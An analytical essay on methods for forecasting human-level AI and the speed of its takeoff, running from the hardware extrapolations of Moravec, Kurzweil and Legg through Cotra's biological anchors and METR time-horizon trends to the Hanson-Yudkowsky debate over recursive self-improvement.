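In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) relied largely on the hardware trend and cited Moravec. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take 67 years at Moravec's growth rate. Vinge thought that in this case the singularity might never happen, because hardware progress would level off once chip design became too complex for people to manage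 and machines could not yet take it over.

Ray Kurzweil answers the worry that growth will level off with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve and reaches its limits, but a new technology replaces it, and the better tools from each stage speed up the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The doubling time had fallen from three years to one, so he used a double exponential growth equation. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

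Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. With computing power doubling every year, however, the higher estimate adds only eleven years to the forecast. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as one human brain by about 2023, and as much as the whole human race by about 2049. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he moved the first date to around 2020. He also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation, in 2029, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". For the software, he counted on researchers copying the brain's design, eventually with scanning robots the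 size of blood cells.

Bostrom (1998) used the same approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, arguing from estimates of the brain's processing power that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century.

By the time Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave this prediction as a probability distribution that peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputers to 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle: "The main question is whether we can find the right algorithms." He was optimistic because neuroscientists had found a recognisable form of reinforcement learning in the brain, and because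 he thought machine learning would probably produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years.

In the comments below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident when people with similar expertise disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, but admitted this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman's objection is a good one, because the supercomputer graph can't justify so narrow a range for an event that, by Legg's own account, depended mainly on algorithms nobody had found.

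Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. He now sees a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). By "minimal AGI" he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

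### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computation it takes to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much it takes to train one. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much training computation that would need, so Cotra used several biological quantities as rival guesses, or anchors:

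- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up.
- The evolution anchor is all the computation that animal nervous systems performed in the course of evolution.
- The genome anchor assumes a neural network with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes of information.
- The neural network anchors assume a network that uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs, and estimate its training cost from how existing networks learn. There are three versions, depending on whether the system must act for seconds, for hours to weeks, or for years before it finds out how well it did.

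These guesses are many powers of ten apart. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low. She then used trends in spending, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms to project how much effective compute the largest training run could use each year. Comparing that projection with the compute required gives the probability that somebody could afford the training run by a given year, though building the system might take longer.

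Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own rounded median was about 2050. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more hope for training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast recent progress. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a substantially weaker milestone than the one in her report.

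Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Epoch AI's later data put the gain at about 200% a year.

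Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 years at the faster one. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 version of researcher Tom Davidson's model, the estimate for AGI was 2030.

The table shows what each forecast required besides a continuing hardware trend.

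| Forecast | Computation needed | Expected source of the software | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1991 | 10^13 per second | Robots that acquire animal abilities in stages | $1,000 hardware by 2030, most human abilities by 2040 |
| Vinge, 1993 | At least that of a brain | Trial and error, perhaps well after the hardware | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
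| Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | About 10^16 per second | Copying the brain's design | $1,000 hardware in the early 2020s, Turing test 2029, singularity 2045 |
| Legg, 2009 | No figure | Machine learning, guided by neuroscience | AGI most likely in 2025, mean 2028 |
| Cotra, 2020 | A weighted range for the whole training run | Steady gains in efficiency | Transformative AI affordable by about 2050 |

### Why the method gives no takeoff speed

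All these forecasts assume that an *input* to AI grows exponentially, or slightly faster in Kurzweil's case, and calculate when it will reach a threshold. The calculation doesn't use the growth exponent, which determines whether self-improvement accelerates. If a $1,000 computer matches a brain in 2030 and Moravec's trend continues, computing will get cheaper no faster than it did before 2030. The same money will buy the computing power of two brains in 2032 and a thousand in 2050.

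Forecasters who expected a fast takeoff therefore had to add another premise. Vinge's was that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times faster and more intelligent than today's, improving their own minds. *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), a blog post about a talk by Legg, describes a different mechanism, in which researchers develop almost human-level algorithms on petaflop computers (10^15 operations per second). When they then run the algorithms on exaflop machines, which are a thousand times faster, superintelligence might suddenly appear. This requires a lot of unused hardware to accumulate before the algorithms arrive.

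Cotra's model did not account for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's version added this feedback, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. Forecasters have to estimate the strength of the feedback from evidence about research, because trends in chip prices provide no evidence of it.

### Anchors, evolution and slower chips

Critics have mostly attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI requires no fixed amount of computation, since the amount depends on how much people know about building minds, and that the amount the brain uses is little guide to it. Estimates of the computation a brain performs over a lifetime support this. At Moravec's 10^13 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^22 operations in thirty years. OpenAI used roughly ten times that to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far from human-level. Kurzweil's figure gives a total of about 2 × 10^25,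 close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was not AGI either. Defenders can reply that machines learn less efficiently than brains. Cotra made a large allowance for this, and her median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28. But the size of that allowance is a guess about algorithms, and the biological anchor was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

Another difficulty is that brains evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and having enough computing power to run one doesn't tell developers how to design it. Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that AI developers would need as much computation as that entire search. This may be much too high, since engineers don't rely on random mutation and can study existing brains. The estimate is also odd because nematode worms account for over 90% of it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues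 that what happens inside individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that leaving such a figure in should cast doubt on the reasoning behind the other anchors.

Alexander replies that it hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and a model with only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days, gives almost the same date. That defends the median but doesn't justify averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several noisy methods measure the same thing, but Cotra's anchors are competing hypotheses, and adding a bad one doesn't correct the others. The report's "ecumenical" approach had been David Roodman's main criticism in his review of an early draft, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

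The hardware trend looked vulnerable after the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds nearly stopped rising. Legg explained in 2009 why this need not stop the growth of total computing power. The energy a processor uses rises with the square of its frequency, so a chip with a hundred times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, does ten times the work for the same energy if the work can be split up. Graphics chips were already moving toward this design, and neural networks run well on them. Supercomputers fell somewhat behind Legg's forecast. In 2022, Frontier became the first to pass 10^18 operations per second on the standard test. Training runs nevertheless grew faster than chips improved, because companies spent much more on them. Kurzweil was right that the trend can continue after one source of growth ends, but spending can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

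A newer objection is that forecasters may have been tracking the wrong input. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence*, GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Alexander regards this as a departure from the trend that is too small to matter over twelve powers of ten, but his critic considers it the sort of change that Yudkowsky had warned would upset the calculation.

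### Were the early dates right?

Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI could complete tasks that take people hours and was about to reach a full day. By December, it often finished software tasks that take people more than a day. It still could not do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, so Legg's most likely year had passed without AGI by that definition. But his range runs to 2036, and neither Vinge's window nor Kurzweil's 2029 has passed. All three forecasts look more accurate than Cotra's 2050, although she built her model much more carefully.

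The method's risky prediction that decades of exponential growth in computing power would continue largely came true. Its claim that human-level AI would follow once computers matched the brain's computing power did much worse. Legg mentioned in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already perform about 10^13 operations per second, at least on matrix multiplication. This met Moravec's original requirement for a whole brain one or two decades early, and supercomputers had met it by the early 2000s. Human-level AI followed in neither case. Moravec's date looks good today partly because he underestimated both how fast computing power would grow and how much of it AI would need.

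The expected routes to the software mostly failed too. The cooking and cleaning robots that Moravec expected by 2010 were still not common in homes in 2026, and AI learned much of its common sense from text, without a body. Researchers did not build AI by copying the brain from scans, the route Kurzweil had hoped for. Legg, who expected learned neural networks and reinforcement learning, came closest. The similar dates were also not reached independently, because Vinge took his hardware estimate from Moravec, and Legg knew Kurzweil's work.

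A weaker version of the idea has held up. Legg argued that more computing power makes it easier to search for good algorithms and lets less efficient ones succeed. If so, AI should improve as computing grows, with no special change when computing power matches the brain's. This fits the record since 2020 better than McCarthy's view that only theory was missing, but it doesn't tell forecasters how much computing human-level AI will need. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates the effective compute required for a milestone from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, whereas Moravec based his estimate on the retina.

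## Extending measured trends in AI capability

Forecasters who relied on the price of computing had to guess how much computing human-level AI would need. Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to measure what AI can do and extend the trend in those measurements. Many use the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

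### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the procedure:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can score. The first suite had 170, mostly in software. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
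2. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. Let each AI model attempt each task about eight times.
4. For each model, fit a curve that predicts its chance of success, p, from the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, the model succeeds at 88% of tasks a tenth as long as h and at 12% of tasks ten times as long as h.

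A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

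The human times also come from people new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the software. A maintainer might therefore need only 7 to 24 minutes for a similar task rated at two hours.

### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). They also saw signs of faster growth since 2024.

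Later data strengthened those signs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated the doubling time over three periods. The last two columns of the table extend each rate from February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon of a working month (167 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
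| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | Late 2027 |

All three rows assume exponential growth. The two-year difference in the last column comes entirely from the choice of starting year.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

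The human timings are less of a problem for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but at a doubling time of 131 days that would move a forecast date by only five months. The doubling time might also change if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

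In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through most of the easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. It can't explain all of it, because horizons also doubled roughly every four months in the harder range, rising from two hours with o3 in April 2025 to about twelve with Opus 4.6 ten months later.

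### The ceiling of the task suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the acceleration of the preceding months might be real or might be a statistical artefact. The long tasks were also the least well measured, since METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite.

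Longer tasks are expensive to time because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would take about a month of work and cost at least $8,000. In November METR nevertheless published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a forecaster can't assume that the time horizon measured on coding tasks applies to all of a researcher's job.

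### Capability indices and Epoch's test

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. This avoids the problem that models soon reach the top of any single test. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The usual way to build an index comes from the statistics of school examinations, and Epoch uses it for a separate mathematics index. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

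p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the results at once. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, so long as other models link the tests together. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The units of ability are arbitrary. Epoch AI scales its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

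Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress on four such measures has sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the others bent upwards by varying amounts, up to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch compared the curves by fitting each to the early data, checking how well it predicted the next six months, then adding one more observation and repeating. This is fairer than choosing the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can closely match the data used to fit it even if it predicts poorly.

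Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor for those three used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for. There was also little data from before reasoning models.

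Epoch's two-line fit shows progress speeding up once, around 2024, and continuing at a steady pace before and after. An intelligence explosion needs the pace to keep rising, so the fit is weaker support for a singularity forecast than the word "acceleration" suggests. Epoch could not rule out a continuing rise, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on any one measure. The three measures that accelerated also cover mostly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training.

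### What "exponential" means on each scale

A straight line on Epoch's charts means exponential growth in hours for METR's time horizon, which Epoch plots as a logarithm, but linear growth for the ECI, whose score it plots directly.

Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved roughly linearly, which some papers contrast with faster progress elsewhere. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its Elo rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third every year. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess favors one over the other. The same is true of the indices, because in the formula above each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds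 of solving a given problem by a fixed factor.

Lewis (2026) is more sceptical in *General capability*. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heating. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks can still show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. This objection has less force when the unit means something in itself. For example, an employer who wants to hand over week-long jobs cares how many hours of work AI can handle, whether or not each extra hour is an equal step in intelligence.

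Taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, but it cannot remove a singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Other changes of scale can remove one. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every ten hours of work, and its error rate falls in a straight line to zero over ten months. The average time between mistakes is 10 hours at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. The time between mistakes has a singularity at ten months because the error rate reaches zero then. Ord uses the physics term *coordinate singularity* for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

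He thinks METR's horizon is a measure of this kind. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on computer tasks like those in the suite, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system could still be far better at harder problems. An infinite horizon also wouldn't do much to shorten the generation time, which has to fall towards zero for a true singularity, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can handle, not how quickly it works.

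### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast based on time horizons is the timelines model for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used the model to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extended METR's trend, using the 80% horizon, then about 15 minutes. In one version of that method, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

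If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones take 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

and the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ (1 − t/40)^(−6.58)

where H₀ is the starting horizon. In terms of the equation dA/dt = kA^r, this is growth with an exponent of 1.15. The limit of 40 months depends on only two numbers, the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which doublings shrink. Data can inform the first. The second is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it: with a reduction of 5% the limit is 80 months, and with 15% it is under 27.

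The starting horizon that METR measured hardly matters. The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of one working year.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 52 months | 30 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 92 months | 36 months |

On the accelerating curve, assuming that AI starts out a thousand times worse delays the forecast date by only half a year. Later measurements can't move the date much unless they change the assumed curve.

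The model was less rigid than this example. Lifland and Jurkovic ran many simulations, drawing the first doubling time and the horizon that a superhuman coder would need from wide ranges. They gave the accelerating curve a probability of somewhat less than half and put most of the rest on ordinary exponential growth. They also assumed that AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder.

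In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main objection was to the accelerating curve, which guaranteed an early date from almost any starting point but which titotal thought the team had barely justified. The critique also found that the assumed speed-up of research, when projected backwards, implied an implausible history of progress, that a graph the team had circulated did not show the model's curve, and that quite different curves fitted the same few data points.

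Lifland replied within days. He accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about the speed-up, and corrected the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date. This is a good argument that the horizon will at some point grow faster than exponentially, but it doesn't support a reduction of 10% per doubling or a start in 2025. Ord's analysis also implies that an infinite horizon is less dramatic than it sounds, because an AI could reach one while remaining limited in other ways.

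Another argument for acceleration is that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks, it should have most of the skills it needs for one of several months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people hold this view. One of his readers objected that a junior developer who handles multi-week features well is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years. Human careers seem to support this objection. METR's longer tasks could show whether AI learns long tasks in the same order as people do.

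The first results fell short of the steepest projection. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the accelerating line on an *AI 2027* graph reached four hours at the end of that year. Todd puts Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about one hour. The best 50% horizon grew faster, from about one hour to twelve in the year to February 2026, doubling about every three months, while the 80% horizon took between four and a half and six months to double. The same models on the same tasks thus support a fast trend or a moderate one, depending on the reliability required. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the forecasting model and revised its dates more than once.

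### The jump in scores in 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her prediction already felt much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two months on the company's own version of the ECI.

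Todd considers four explanations. The result could be a fluke. Anthropic could have used an unusually large training run, bringing forward gains that the next models could not repeat. AI could have begun to acquire the general skills that make long tasks easy, or it could already be speeding up Anthropic's research enough to triple the pace. He finds the first two most plausible.

Some evidence supports the larger training run, since Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. The feedback loop has less support, because Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, and Todd calculates that AI's help was too small to have produced the jump.

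The size of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic calculated that if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, its index went from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If the change came one model later, with Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4. A single model accounts for most of the difference. According to outside estimates, Mythos's score converted to Epoch's scale is roughly on the existing trend for models from all companies. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, but a reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data. If the data were the same, part of the jump may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

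By November, METR's assessment of Anthropic had provided more data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted them and found that they fitted a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, a larger model and a real acceleration both contributed. But dprkay had expected that combination, and the slope depends on a handful of models from one company.

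Scores may also have risen faster than usefulness because companies train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. If so, reinforcement learning would have been another temporary boost, though one that lasted for years.

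Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI's performance in their own research work. For the same models, he estimates METR-style 80% horizons from ECI scores and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario is over 110 times too high. Some gap was to be expected because METR's contractors took much longer than its staff, and Naam's horizons are converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates. Slower growth would be more damaging to the extrapolations, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. That finding covers only four months at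 one company, and Anthropic, whose models prompted the dispute, has not published comparable figures.

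## Why a sudden jump past human ability was expected, and the case against it

The expectation of a fast takeoff predates all the capability trends that forecasters now extend. Its best-known defences date from 2008 to 2014, and many people working on AI safety still held it in 2018. Its defenders reasoned from past growth in things such as hominid brains, computer chips and economies, and they disagreed with their critics about which of these a self-improving AI would resemble.

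### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff improve its other tools. UberTool keeps nearly all the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

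Hanson's real test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to build better ones, but the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this is because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

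Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. His argument relied heavily on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or design. Engelbart's tools didn't change his researchers' brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing that does the research. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term "recursivity".

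One team's failure is weak evidence about AI, but it illustrates Hanson's objection to the premise that improvements stay inside one project. He listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including information leaks, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another. He thought the rise of farming and industry gave winners a less lopsided advantage than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

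Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that change could be extremely fast, but disagreed about whether one AI would get far ahead of everybody else. In another post from that year, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Hanson counted perhaps four transitions to faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their statistics he extrapolated that after the next transition, total output would double every week to month. Yudkowsky puts the doubling time of today's world economy at roughly fifteen years.

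### Yudkowsky's returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's 2013 report sets out his side in detail. It centers on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability an AI gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k further neutrons, so the reaction died away if k was below 1 and grew if it was above. The physicists reached a k of 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

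The number of neutrons grew that slowly because a small share of them, about 0.6%, came out late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the neutrons released at once had alone reached the same multiplication factor, k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each round would have multiplied the neutrons by the same amount but taken less time. Ord later drew this distinction between gains and generation times.

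Yudkowsky applies the image to three scenarios:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and self-improvement soon peters out. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI joins the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
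- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** One AI rewrites its software or gets hold of existing computers, and uses each gain to make the next.

Yudkowsky's belief in the third scenario depends on the premises that returns stay high over many rounds and that the AI can collect them without long waits, such as the time needed to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is hominid evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the later steps were apparently not exponentially harder. Brain size is further evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, more efficient neural wiring should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead, brains grew to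 about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that if blind selection at a steady pace could do this, designers who get better at designing should make accelerating progress.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a research group's review of such arguments, raises two doubts about the comparison with human evolution. Evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so humans' sudden success at them may reveal little about how hard intelligence is to improve. That success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to smarter individuals. Yudkowsky concedes that selection pressure probably rose over hominid history, and that the difficulty curves for evolution and engineering almost certainly differ. The fossil record counts against the fizzle scenario, because hominids became far more capable without exponentially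 larger brains, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI would improve.

Yudkowsky also argued that progress should speed up once much faster minds do the research. When he first met Ray Kurzweil, he asked why a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, kept the same slope past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that such machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the cause backwards, because engineers produce the trend and much faster engineers should produce a steeper one. He compares this reasoning to the mistake, identified by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, of relying on a statistical link between inflation and unemployment that broke once policy changed.

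This is a good objection to extending any trend in AI straight through the automation of AI research. It gives a reason to expect the curve to bend upward, but doesn't show by how much. Yudkowsky says his model makes only vague qualitative predictions, and he leaves the time to superintelligence open, from seconds to years. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), an announcement from the institute where he worked, presents the report as an account of an open problem. Hanson objected that quantities nobody had observed, like the "difficulty" of improving a mind, should first prove useful on familiar cases.

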